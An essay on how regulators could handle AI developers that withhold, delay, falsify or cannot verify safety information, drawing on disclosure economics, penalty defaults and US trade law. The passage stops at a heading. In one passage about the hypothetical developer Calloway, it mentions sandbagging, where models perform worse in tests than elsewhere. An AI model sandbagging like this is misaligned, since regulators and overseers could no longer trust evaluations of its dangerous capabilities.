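# Default inferences and penalties for AI developers who withhold or misreport safety information

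## Why regulators need a rule for missing safety information

Regulators of complex products depend on facts that the maker holds. A drug agency learns about side effects from the company that ran the trials, and an AI regulator learns what a model can do largely from the company that trained it. Sometimes the company does not provide those facts. A default consequence is what happens under a rule when information is missing, late, false or impossible to check. The regulator may, for instance, use other evidence, assume the worst, refuse a permit or impose a fine.

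The question became practical for AI on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that the EU AI Act of 2024 places on providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many kinds of task, and other firms can build them into many products. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first such requests within the month. A request for information is a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers, and only some kinds are binding.

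### One request and five ways for it to fail

Norbridge, an invented developer, plans to release a new model on 1 May. The regulator wants to know whether the model could help a person with no training in biology to make a dangerous pathogen. On 1 March it asks Norbridge for the results of its tests on that capability, and it allows 30 days for the answer. Before the release date it has to decide whether to insist on extra safeguards. Five things can go wrong:

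1. Norbridge sends nothing (silence).
2. Norbridge sends everything, truthfully, in September, when the public has had the model for four months (lateness).
3. Norbridge sends two pages of average scores and leaves out the one test in which the model gave real help (an incomplete answer).
4. Norbridge reports that the model failed tasks which it in fact completed (a false answer).
5. Norbridge sends all it has, and all of it is true, but the regulator has no means of confirming it (an honest answer that nobody can check).

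A regulator can detect a missing or late answer by checking the deadline. To notice that an answer is incomplete, the regulator has to know what a complete one would contain, and often nobody has settled that. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on models that developers use inside their own companies. Detecting a false answer requires checking it against records, tests or witnesses that the firm does not control. When nobody can check an answer, the regulator has little way to tell whether it is honest or a careful lie.

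A rule that attaches consequences only to silence achieves little, because Norbridge can satisfy it with the two pages of averages. If lawmakers also punish thin answers but give the regulator no way to verify answers, the easiest way for a developer with something to hide to avoid punishment is to give a long, confident and false answer.

### What the developer knows

A regulated firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. In AI the gap is wide. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report to governments, including the results of internal and external safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses, and plans for upcoming training runs. Outsiders see only as much of this information as developers choose to publish, which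 is little. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, major developers scored on average 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

The problem is worse for unreleased models. When a model is on the market, users complain about it and researchers test it, which gives regulators some evidence. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside the company produces no such evidence, so a regulator cannot independently establish that it exists or what it can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Kwon and Casper add that some internal versions comply with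 any request, because staff find a model without refusals more useful for research. They also describe a circular problem in the law. To show that a statute covers a developer, the regulator may need to know how much computation went into a model or what the model can do, but it cannot compel the developer to disclose those facts until it has shown that the statute applies. The regulator in the Norbridge case at least knows whom to ask, and about what.

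Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), attribute regulators' lack of safety information to limited expertise inside government, poor visibility into proprietary systems and firms' use of trade secrecy. Their example is Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, who publicly warned about biological risks from AI while the internal studies behind the warning stayed unpublished. Because the firm was raising the alarm, the example illustrates that a developer can withhold evidence without wanting to look safer than it is. Some reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a model secure, are legitimate.

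Nor can the regulator close the gap by repeating the developer's work. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The United States' AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing such models, had a budget of $10 million for the fiscal year 2024, by the figures of Gailmard and colleagues. The EU's AI Office employed about 125 people in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

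### Deciding with an empty file

Suppose that Norbridge has sent nothing by 1 May. The regulator's options then depend on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question. Lawyers divide it into the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the matter is still in doubt after all the evidence has been presented. An authority that wants to restrict a company ordinarily carries both.

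The regulator cannot meet that burden without evidence. If it drops the matter, Norbridge avoids the safeguards by keeping quiet, even though it is the only party able to settle the question. If the regulator orders the safeguards anyway, Norbridge will have a good case for asking a court to annul the order.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a broader form of this bind the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. This is partly nobody's fault, because much of the evidence does not exist yet. In the Norbridge case, however, some of the evidence may well exist, and the party that holds it gains from the delay.

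A regulator can sometimes test the model itself, and the AI Office has the power to do so. But testing takes access, staff and time, and Norbridge's regulator has only until 1 May. According to The New Indian Express, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, not because the company refused.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have an incentive to suppress documents about dangers when no law makes them keep records and open them to scrutiny, because an opposing lawyer could later use those documents in court. They may volunteer only information that makes them look good. Energy companies have behaved this way before. Bommasani and colleagues recall that these companies predicted global warming accurately in their own research while stressing the uncertainty in public.

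A default consequence can change who benefits from missing information. It is called a penalty default if lawmakers set it against the better-informed party to give that party a reason to disclose. The hope is that most developers will prefer the truth about their model to whatever the regulator would otherwise assume. Economists call a stronger version of this idea unravelling, a chain of reasoning by which every firm except the worst discloses because others read silence as bad news. Real firms may or may not behave this way.

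### Five responses and who has to prove what

Suppose independent testers have run a comparable pathogen test on three similar models from other companies, and those models completed 10, 20 and 40 percent of the tasks. The regulator could use these figures in place of Norbridge's own. Trade law calls such substitutes "facts available", meaning evidence from other sources that an authority uses in place of what a party failed to supply. Trade investigators use them when exporters don't answer their questions. A neutral regulator would look for the most probable figure and might settle on 20 percent. A regulator that draws an adverse inference chooses a possible figure that is unfavorable to the party that failed to supply the information, and settles on 40 percent. It could not reasonably choose 100 percent, because it has no evidence for that figure.

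The other responses do not require an estimate. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that stands unless the affected party disproves it. In this case, the conclusion is that Norbridge has breached its duty to make the model safe. Withholding permission keeps the model off the market until Norbridge answers. A procedural fine penalizes failing to answer or answering falsely, and is separate from any fine for unsafe conduct.

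| Response | What the regulator does about Norbridge | Who then carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap neutrally | Takes the most probable result, 20 percent | The regulator, which has to show that the substitute evidence supports its finding |
| Fill the gap adversely | Takes the worst result with a basis in evidence, 40 percent | The regulator, for the failure to answer and for the basis of its reading; Norbridge then has to produce the real result to displace it |
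| Presume a breach | Treats the model as unsafe in law | The regulator, for the failure to answer; Norbridge, for the model's safety |
| Withhold permission | Keeps the model off the market | Norbridge, from the start |
| Fine | Charges Norbridge for the failure to answer | The regulator, which has to prove the failure; the burden on the model's safety stays where it was |

The fine may get Norbridge to answer, but if the company pays without answering, the regulator knows no more about pathogens than it did in March and still has to decide about the safeguards. The other responses all give the regulator something to act on by 1 May, though they will sometimes be wrong. For example, Norbridge's model might have scored 5 percent. A regulator with the necessary powers can combine responses, for instance by fining Norbridge for not answering and estimating the score in the meantime.

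Withholding permission is the most powerful of the five in the Norbridge case, because the regulator does not have to prove anything about the danger. But it works only when the developer needs permission, and a company that uses a model only on its own premises may never need it. Kwon and Casper observe that most current AI duties begin at external release. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans and results before and during testing.

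False answers complicate every row of the table. The regulator can prove that Norbridge stayed silent by showing that it received no reply. But before it can fine Norbridge for lying or replace the lie with other facts, it has to find out that Norbridge lied, which requires the independent checks whose absence caused the problem.

### Unwilling developers and unable ones

Three hypothetical companies each leave the regulator not knowing whether their model can help someone make a pathogen, but for different reasons. Norbridge, which could have answered and did not, is now assumed to be hiding a bad result. Eastmoor never ran the test. Calloway ran it carefully, got a low score and sent the regulator everything, but no known method can confirm that the score reflects what the model can do.

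Calloway's problem is common. Researchers have observed models that perform worse in tests than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it did not display it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that disclosure rules in general may require information that is impossible to collect.

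The distinction matters because the responses rest on different assumptions about the firm. An adverse inference makes sense if a developer with a good result would have shown it. That fits Norbridge but not Eastmoor, which has no result to hide, and it is plainly unfair to Calloway. A fine makes sense only if the firm could have complied, and fining a firm will not produce a measuring method that science lacks. Whether a fine suits Eastmoor depends on whether the law required the test; if it did, the fine is really for failing to test. A presumption of breach is rebuttable only if someone can produce evidence against it, so where the science cannot provide that evidence, the presumption amounts to a ban.

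The regulator can refuse Calloway permission because nobody knows whether the model is safe, without accusing the company of anything. This may be the right decision for a capability this dangerous. But a precautionary refusal can hurt an honest firm and deprive people of a harmless model. A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may help. Calloway could use one to explain how much its tests cover and which other safeguards address the rest, so the regulator would at least have an argument to judge instead of only a score.

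Regulators can't simply excuse developers who are unable to provide safety information and pursue those who are unwilling, because a developer can cause its own inability. Eastmoor may have skipped the test because it expected a bad result, and if "we never looked" is a full excuse, not looking becomes the safest policy for every developer. Inconclusive results raise a milder form of the same suspicion, since the developer may have chosen to leave the question open. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions.

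The regulator therefore has to ask whether a careful developer in the same position would have had the answer by the deadline. If so, Eastmoor's ignorance deserves much the same treatment as Norbridge's concealment. If not, punishment would serve no purpose, but the regulator still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept in a product that people can already use or soon will.

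## When silence can be read as bad news

Norbridge left the regulator's questions about pathogens unanswered. If the unravelling argument is right, every firm except the worst ends up disclosing, so Norbridge shouldn't count on the regulator treating its model like any other.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a box that may hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller may leave the label blank or write something vague, but may not lie. A customer who sees a blank label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves essentially the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. Milgrom called the customer's attitude "extreme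 skepticism" and mentioned a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another case.

### How silence unravels

Suppose ten developers each have one model, with risk levels running from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous) and one model at each level. Each developer knows its own model's level, but the regulator knows only how the levels are spread. The regulator imposes safeguards in proportion to the risk level it believes a model has, so every developer wants a low rating. The regulator starts by rating every silent developer's model at 5.5, the average of all ten.

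| Round | Developers still silent | Their average, which the regulator assigns to silence | Who now does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levels 1 to 10 | 5.5 | Levels 1 to 5 |
| 2 | Levels 6 to 10 | 8 | Levels 6 and 7 |
| 3 | Levels 8 to 10 | 9 | Level 8 |
| 4 | Levels 9 and 10 | 9.5 | Level 9 |
| 5 | Level 10 | 10 | Nobody |

A developer at level 10 gains nothing by disclosing its level, but the regulator can now infer it from the developer's silence. The rounds only make the reasoning easier to follow. Developers and a regulator who can think it through would reach the last row immediately.

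The process cannot stop halfway because the safest developer in any silent group is safer than the group's average. If it stays silent, it is rated as less safe than it is, so it discloses. The same then holds for the next safest. This doesn't depend on competition, since Grossman showed that even a monopolist selling to one-time customers would disclose everything.

He asked whether the law needs to require disclosure or only forbid lying. Under his assumptions a ban on lies is enough, because customers' suspicion of silence gives firms a reason to disclose. If those assumptions held for AI developers, a regulator would have little use for a special rule about silence. But they are demanding. Disclosure has to be free, and the reader has to be able to check it, know that the firm holds the information, and assume the worst when the firm withholds it. Milgrom pointed out how much this requires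 of the reader, who in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### Developers with nothing to report

Silence is harder to interpret when some developers have no results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not damage the business. One answer, which later economists built on, is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

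Suppose that 30% of developers have no test results and cannot prove it, and that they are no safer or riskier than the rest, so their average level is 5.5. The other 70% know their level, with each of the ten levels equally common. The regulator again starts by rating silence at 5.5, and levels 1 to 5 disclose. The silent group now consists of the untested developers and those that know they are at levels 6 to 10, and its average is 6.8. Level 6 therefore discloses too. That leaves levels 7 to 10, whose own average is 8.5 and who make up four tenths of the informed developers:

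- The untested developers are 0.30 of the total and contribute 0.30 × 5.5 = 1.65.
- The informed but silent ones are 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 of the total and contribute 0.28 × 8.5 = 2.38.
- The average of the silent group is (1.65 + 2.38) ÷ (0.30 + 0.28) = 4.03 ÷ 0.58, or about 6.9.

A developer at level 7 would now get a slightly worse rating by disclosing, so the process stops. The developer at level 10 gets a rating about three levels better than it deserves. But more than half of the silent developers (0.30 of 0.58) are hiding nothing, and they get a rating considerably worse than their average level of 5.5.

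The calculation uses a formula from *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for students at Stanford. Applying it to other proportions of untested developers shows how quickly silence becomes weaker evidence of bad news as that proportion rises.

| Developers without results | Informed developers that disclose | Average level of the silent group | Share of the silent group that is hiding nothing |
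|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Levels 1 to 9 | 10 | 0% |
| 10% | Levels 1 to 8 | 8.1 | 36% |
| 30% | Levels 1 to 6 | 6.9 | 52% |
| 50% | Levels 1 to 6 | 6.4 | 71% |
| 80% | Levels 1 to 5 | 5.8 | 89% |

Informed developers that are safer than average disclose in every row, and Smith proves that this holds in general. The developers that stay silent are the ones a safety regulator most wants to hear from. Smith also notes a later result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), which implies that the process settles on the highest average risk that any pattern of silence could produce. In the 30% case, a regulator can defend a rating of 6.9 as an honest estimate. A higher rating, like 8 or 10, needs some other reason, such as pushing developers to disclose.

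A regulator therefore gains a good deal just by finding out who has run the tests. If it can reduce the share of developers who can plausibly claim ignorance from 30% to 10%, developers at levels 7 and 8 disclose as well, without the regulator seeing any results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the underlying point, for witnesses as well as sellers, that unravelling breaks down when listeners doubt both the facts and whether the speaker knows them. It uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former United States attorney general whose motives as a witness remained unclear a decade later.

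Smith says that the same model covers a manager who has information but cannot credibly share it. Calloway is in that position because no known method could confirm the low score. A regulator that disregards unverifiable results will group Calloway with developers that ran no test and developers that are hiding a bad result.

Grossman saw warranties as a partial remedy for claims that nobody can check. A buyer may be unable to verify how well a car was built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows the car is good can therefore offer a full warranty against breakdowns, and buyers should be wary of a seller who offers less. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms. This would be informative for failures that are visible and that the developer can afford to compensate. It would be much less informative for a pathogen, because the guarantee pays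 out only after the disaster and no developer could pay for the damage.

### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) studied managers who always have the information but incur a cost when they disclose it. That cost may come from producing and verifying the evidence, or from the harm when competitors learn from it.

In the earlier example, ten developers all know their level. If each finds disclosing as unpleasant as a rating two levels worse, a developer at level 3 will disclose if the regulator rates silence at more than 5. Silence is first rated at 5.5, so levels 1 to 3 disclose at once, and levels 4 and 5 follow as the average of the silent group rises. Disclosure then stops, with levels 6 to 10 silent and rated at 8. Level 6 would be no better off disclosing, because its true rating plus the two levels for disclosing also comes to 8. If disclosing were as unpleasant as a rating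 4.5 levels worse, even the safest developer would have no reason to disclose.

Silence in this model is still bad news on average, but the regulator can no longer assume the worst about each silent firm. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's finding that a firm needs better news before it will disclose when the fixed cost of disclosure is higher. Verrecchia also found that a firm will disclose worse news when its information is more precise, because withholding precise information does it more damage. For AI, this is a reason to develop better tests, apart from their scientific value, because a developer has less to lose by withholding a score that everybody regards as noise.

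Whether silence suggests bad news also depends on what kind of good news a firm could be withholding. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that helps them. A firm will announce that its own costs have fallen, but may keep quiet about strong demand that could attract rivals. A developer whose model is safe because of an unusual filtering method may also have good news that would help competitors, if it can prove the model's safety only by describing the method. A regulator can limit what competitors learn by receiving the evidence in confidence, which is one reason to expect more from disclosure to a regulator than from disclosure to the public.

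### When the regulator cannot read everything

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb. A sceptical buyer infers that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported.

If Norbridge ran 20 tests and the regulator has time to review only five, the regulator should expect Norbridge to submit the five with the best results, and should assume that the other 15 went no better than the weakest of those. But it can infer this only if it knows there were 20 tests. If it believes there were five, Norbridge's selection looks like a complete and reassuring record. The regulator might do better to ask for a list of every test and choose five itself, so that Norbridge doesn't make the selection.

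### Are readers suspicious enough?

In all these models, the reader draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether people do so. One participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another, the receiver, or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. The theory predicts that every sender with a 2 or more will reveal it, so receivers should interpret silence as a 1.

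Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, but they withheld more than the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. Many receivers thought that hidden numbers were higher than they were. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected high guesses withheld more. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to receivers who were not sceptical enough.

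Suppose a lenient regulator always rates silence from any of the ten developers at 7.5. Developers at levels 1 to 7 then disclose, and those at levels 8 to 10 stay silent. The silent developers' models average 9, so the regulator underestimates them by 1.5 levels on average, and it never learns which of the three is the worst.

Regulators employ specialists, who may not make the same mistakes as participants in a short game. But in the experiment, receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback about what silence had concealed. This is worrying because an AI regulator deals with few developers and may never discover what a silent one knew. Feedback will be scarcest for rare and catastrophic dangers.

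*Complex Disclosure* (2022), by the same three economists, extended the earlier experiment. Senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in working them out. A duty to disclose would not have protected those receivers without a rule about the form of the report.

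### Writing suspicion into law

A regulator may understand what silence suggests and still be unable to act on it. Milgrom assumed a buyer who is free to buy less whenever the salesman is evasive. A regulator that carries the burden of proof lacks that freedom, because a court may refuse to accept "they would have told us if the news were good" as evidence. The regulator may also back down. It can easily announce months ahead that it will treat silence as the worst case, but it may settle for something milder once customers are waiting for the model and the developer is threatening to launch it elsewhere. A developer that expects this will stay silent. Writing the default into law in advance makes the threat more credible, since it leaves the regulator less room to retreat.

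The theory of penalty defaults comes from contract law. When a contract did not cover the event that led to a dispute, the usual answer was that courts should supply the term most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would not want, so that this party has a reason to raise the matter during negotiations.

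Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, which kept the mill idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because it had no reason to foresee them. Ayres and Gertner argue that this rule gives a customer with an unusual amount at stake a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. The carrier can then take more care and charge for it. If carriers were liable for every loss, such a customer could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price.

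A penalty default can make more developers disclose than a sceptical estimate does. Suppose again that disclosing is as bad for each of the ten developers as being rated two levels riskier. When the regulator rated silence at its true average of 8, developers at levels 1 to 5 disclosed. If the law fixes the rating at 10, those at levels 6 and 7 also disclose. A penalty equivalent to a rating of 12.5, which is harsher than any real risk level, would make all ten disclose. But a harsh default also penalises developers with nothing to report. In the case where 30% had no results, a fixed rating of 10 would overstate their risk by 4.5 levels on average, and they could correct this only if they were able to run the test.

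The theory has critics. Jason Johnston argued in 1990 that a customer may stay silent even under the rule in *Hadley*, because a carrier with market power can use the disclosure to charge more. His objection resembles Verrecchia's point about costs, in that an unpleasant default prompts disclosure only if it is worse for the silent party than what the other side will do with the information. Eric Posner went further in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), arguing that the supposed examples, including *Hadley*, have more ordinary explanations and that courts do not set defaults to force people to disclose information. Ayres replied the same year that such defaults do exist and that they should.

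Posner's criticism matters less for a safety statute than for the theory of contract, because a legislature can adopt a penalty default openly, regardless of what judges were doing in 1854. But it does mean that contract law offers no settled record of success for legislators to rely on. A default also cannot influence a party that has never heard of it. Large AI developers have lawyers to tell them about the rule, but a small firm that adapts somebody else's model may learn of it only when the regulator applies it. Trade investigations offer some evidence on the separate question of whether real firms respond to such threats.

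### Choosing not to know

The most serious objection to reading silence as bad news is that a developer can avoid bad results by not looking for them. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose can make this problem worse.

Suppose that a statute requires developers to report any test results they have, and that they comply. A developer that reports nothing must then have no results, and a regulator that wants to be fair and accurate has to rate it at the average, 5.5. A developer that runs the test will get a level between 1 and 10, and the average of those is also 5.5. Testing therefore gains it nothing on average, and it won't test if the test costs money. Eastmoor, which skipped its test because it expected a bad result, has even less reason to test. If its engineers privately suspect that the model is at level 8, skipping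 the test gives it a rating two and a half levels better than the one they expect from testing.

In the earlier case, by contrast, 30% of developers had no results, the others were free to hide theirs, and the regulator rated silence at 6.9. A developer that ran the test could disclose a good result and hide a bad one, which brought its rating to 4.9 on average and gave it a clear reason to test. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, sellers likewise test and disclose when the law lets them stay silent, because buyers would otherwise suspect them of hiding something. Once the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they find, buyers can believe a seller who claims not to have tested, so sellers may prefer not to test.

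Steven Shavell, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), added that testing costs more for some sellers than for others, and that buyers cannot see how much. Some sellers therefore have no results to disclose, and sellers with bad results can pretend to be among them. A duty to disclose prevents this but also makes testing less attractive, since sellers can no longer discard a disappointing result. Shavell did not think less testing was always bad. Sellers sometimes spend more on testing than the information is worth to society, because a good result lets them charge more even if it does not help anyone use the product better. This argument for less testing is weak for dangerous capabilities, because a regulator that knows about one can order safeguards before people get hurt.

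The usual reply is to require the test as well as the result. The default then applies to developers that have not tested, so they can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. If the law rates an untested model at 10, a developer with no idea of its model's level can expect running the test to improve its rating by 4.5 levels. Even Eastmoor, which expects an 8, can expect an improvement of two levels. The regulator's task also becomes easier, because it only has to determine whether Eastmoor ran the required test, not whether Eastmoor is concealing a result.

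The regulator must then specify the test in enough detail that a developer cannot comply by running a weak one. If the law requires only "an evaluation of biological risk", Eastmoor can choose easy questions, give the model little time to answer them and truthfully report that it found nothing. A detailed specification prevents this, but it goes out of date as models improve and cannot cover a danger nobody has thought of yet. Writing a good one also requires knowledge of what the models can do, and the developers hold much of it.

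## The facts-available rule in trade law, step by step

A dumping margin is the difference between the price an exporter charges at home and the lower price it charges in the United States, usually expressed as a percentage of the US price. The US Commerce Department sets import duties to match that margin, but the figures are in the exporter's books abroad, and Commerce has no power to subpoena them. It therefore needs substitute figures when the exporter won't provide them.

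If a firm sells a valve for $100 at home and $80 in the United States, the difference is $20 and the margin is 25%. Real cases involve many sales, each adjusted for costs, and Commerce collects the data through long questionnaires. It uses a similar procedure for foreign subsidies, which it offsets with countervailing duties. Updegraff (2018), in *Striking a Balance Between Necessity and Fairness*, explains that the threat of an unfavourable finding pushes firms to answer, as a subpoena does elsewhere. The International Trade Commission, which decides whether the imports injure an American industry, does have subpoena power, though not over documents abroad. It rarely draws adverse inferences, because its decisions affect every firm in the industry and not only the one that failed to respond.

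### Five triggers

The U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, section 1677e of title 19, obliges Commerce to use "facts otherwise available" in any of five situations:

1. Necessary information is missing from the record.
2. A party withholds information that Commerce requested.
3. A party misses the deadline or ignores the required form.
4. A party significantly impedes the proceeding.
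5. A party supplies information that Commerce cannot verify.

These nearly match the five ways Norbridge's answer could fail, but none is specifically for a false answer. The rule usually applies to a lying exporter only after Commerce has checked its answer, typically by sending officials to compare it with invoices, ledgers and production records. Trade lawyers call this check verification, and courts have likened it to an audit.

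None of the triggers requires Commerce to show bad faith. In *Hung Vuong Corporation v. United States*, Judge Baker (2020) stresses that if necessary information is missing, the reason is irrelevant at this stage. He warns that the phrase "adverse facts available", which lawyers tend to treat as a single step, merges two separate findings. Commerce first finds that information is missing. It may fill the gap with unfavourable facts only if it also finds that the party failed to cooperate.

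This separation is better than a single rule about silence at distinguishing developers who are unable to comply from those who are unwilling. Calloway sent the regulator everything, but nobody could confirm its low score. Under the trade rule, the regulator would have to look for other evidence, but it would have no grounds yet for choosing the evidence least favorable to Calloway. Commerce sometimes stops at this neutral stage. After a court sent back its earlier decision in a case about a company called Risen, Commerce replaced the unreported consumption rates with averages of the rates Risen had reported for the relevant products, according to the 2021 judgment on FindLaw. It drew no adverse inference, though it recorded that it was acting under protest.

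### The chance to correct an answer

Before Commerce relies on other facts, section 1677m(d) requires it to tell a party promptly what is wrong with its response. Commerce must also let the party fix or explain the problem, as far as is practicable within the time limits.

Two disputes over Korean power transformers show how much this step can matter. In one annual review, Commerce changed how it treated revenue from services that accompanied the transformers. Commerce claimed that section 1677m(d) did not apply, and it did not let the manufacturer, Hyundai, add information relevant to the new method, according to Justia's summary of *Hitachi Energy USA, Inc. v. United States* (2022). The case went to the trade court four times. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, finally decided that Hyundai had a right to supplement the record and that Commerce could not accuse the company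 of shirking its obligations, as Trade Law Daily's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing Bid Over Decision Reversing AFA for Transformers* (2022) reports.

*Hyundai Electric & Energy Systems Co., Ltd. v. United States* (Reyna, 2021) describes the other dispute, which Hyundai lost. The company had disclosed that it shifted costs between projects in its accounts so that each transformer appeared profitable. Commerce asked for an itemised list of the differences between those accounts and the costs Hyundai had reported, then sent two follow-up questionnaires. Hyundai supplied the requested detail for only one of six categories of cost, and said that nobody could trace the cost shifts for silicon steel, its largest material input. Commerce decided that the data were not worth verifying and imposed a margin of 60.81%, which the Federal Circuit upheld. Unlike in the services dispute, Commerce had told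 Hyundai exactly what was missing and had given it time to respond.

A party can also protect itself by promptly telling Commerce that it cannot supply the data in the required form and suggesting another form, which Commerce must then consider. If necessary information arrived on time, is complete enough to be reliable, and is something Commerce can verify and use without undue difficulty, and the party did its best, Commerce may not ignore the information merely because it is imperfect.

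Baker reads the right to correct an answer under section 1677m(d) as not applying to problems that Commerce discovers during verification. Verification is meant to confirm earlier answers, not to let a firm replace them. If the right applied at that stage, an exporter could submit a flattering figure and correct it only if an inspector noticed.

A deficiency notice would help less with Norbridge's two pages of averages. Commerce knows in general what an exporter's accounts should include, but the regulator cannot ask for the result of a test it has never heard of.

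### "To the best of its ability"

To draw an adverse inference, Commerce must find that the party failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability". The Federal Circuit explained in *Nippon Steel* (2003) that Commerce must first show that a reasonable and responsible firm would have known it had to keep the information. Commerce must then show that the firm answered inadequately because it had not kept the required records, or had not made its maximum effort to find the information in them. Commerce does not have to prove that the firm meant to obstruct it.

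Commerce applied the rule to Hung Vuong, a Vietnamese fish producer that had not kept its records. It initially gave the company a margin of zero, based on the data the company had submitted. Officials then went to Vietnam to check the data. They found that Hung Vuong had discarded the production orders sent to its factories and the source documents for fish feed, its largest farming cost, keeping only monthly summaries of the feed. Staff deleted sales emails after a few months to save server space, and when one saleswoman left, the company deleted all of hers. In its written answers, Hung Vuong had claimed to keep the feed and production records for many years. Commerce rejected all its data and set a duty of $3.87 per kilogram, or about 100%.

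Hung Vuong argued that it had merely followed its normal business practice. Baker took this seriously because Commerce's standard questionnaire asked only for documents that a firm maintained in the normal course of business, so a newcomer might reasonably have thrown the rest away. But Hung Vuong had been through these reviews before. It knew from the outline Commerce sends before each inspection which documents the officials would want, so it should have kept them. Baker added that the company's inaccurate statements about its record-keeping would have justified the adverse inference anyway.

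The same reasoning applies to Eastmoor, which never ran the pathogen test. Its ignorance would count as a failure to cooperate if the regulator had told developers in advance to run the test and keep the results. Without such notice, the regulator would struggle to show that a responsible developer would have known to do so. A rule on missing information therefore depends on an earlier rule about what firms must record.

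The failure must also concern the investigation itself. Commerce imposed the harshest treatment on Dalian Meisen, a producer that had deceived American consumers in its advertising. The U.S. Court of International Trade sent the decision back in *Slip Op. 21-158* (2021) because the producer had answered Commerce truthfully. Commerce has no authority to police false advertising and could not use the facts-available rule to do so indirectly.

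### Partial and total use

Commerce can take adverse facts from the petition that started the case, from its final decision in the original investigation, from earlier reviews or from anything else on the record. The exporter's American competitors file the petition, so it is not a neutral source.

How much Commerce replaces depends on how much of the firm's data it can still trust. With partial adverse facts, it keeps the usable data and fills a specific gap, often with the least favourable figure in the firm's own submission. If the missing information is central to the calculation or none of the reported data are reliable, Commerce applies total adverse facts, usually discarding all the firm's data and taking a rate from elsewhere.

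An invented case shows why an authority might want the harsher option. An exporter reports 80% of its sales by value. The average margin on them is 10%, and the highest on any single sale is 40%. It hides the other 20%, on which the true margin is 60%. The petition alleges a margin of 90%.

| What Commerce does about the hidden sales | Calculation | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the truth | (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 60) | 20% |
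| Fills the gap neutrally, with the reported average | (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 10) | 10% |
| Uses partial adverse facts, with the highest reported sale | (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 40) | 16% |
| Uses total adverse facts, with the petition rate | Petition rate | 90% |

The exporter gains from hiding the sales if Commerce fills the gap neutrally. It still gains a little under partial adverse facts, because the hidden sales are worse than anything it has reported. Partial adverse facts would deter an exporter whose hidden sales were ordinary, but only total adverse facts would deter this one. Total adverse facts would also apply to an exporter that lost the same records by accident, if Commerce found it had been careless.

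### The Russian magnesium case

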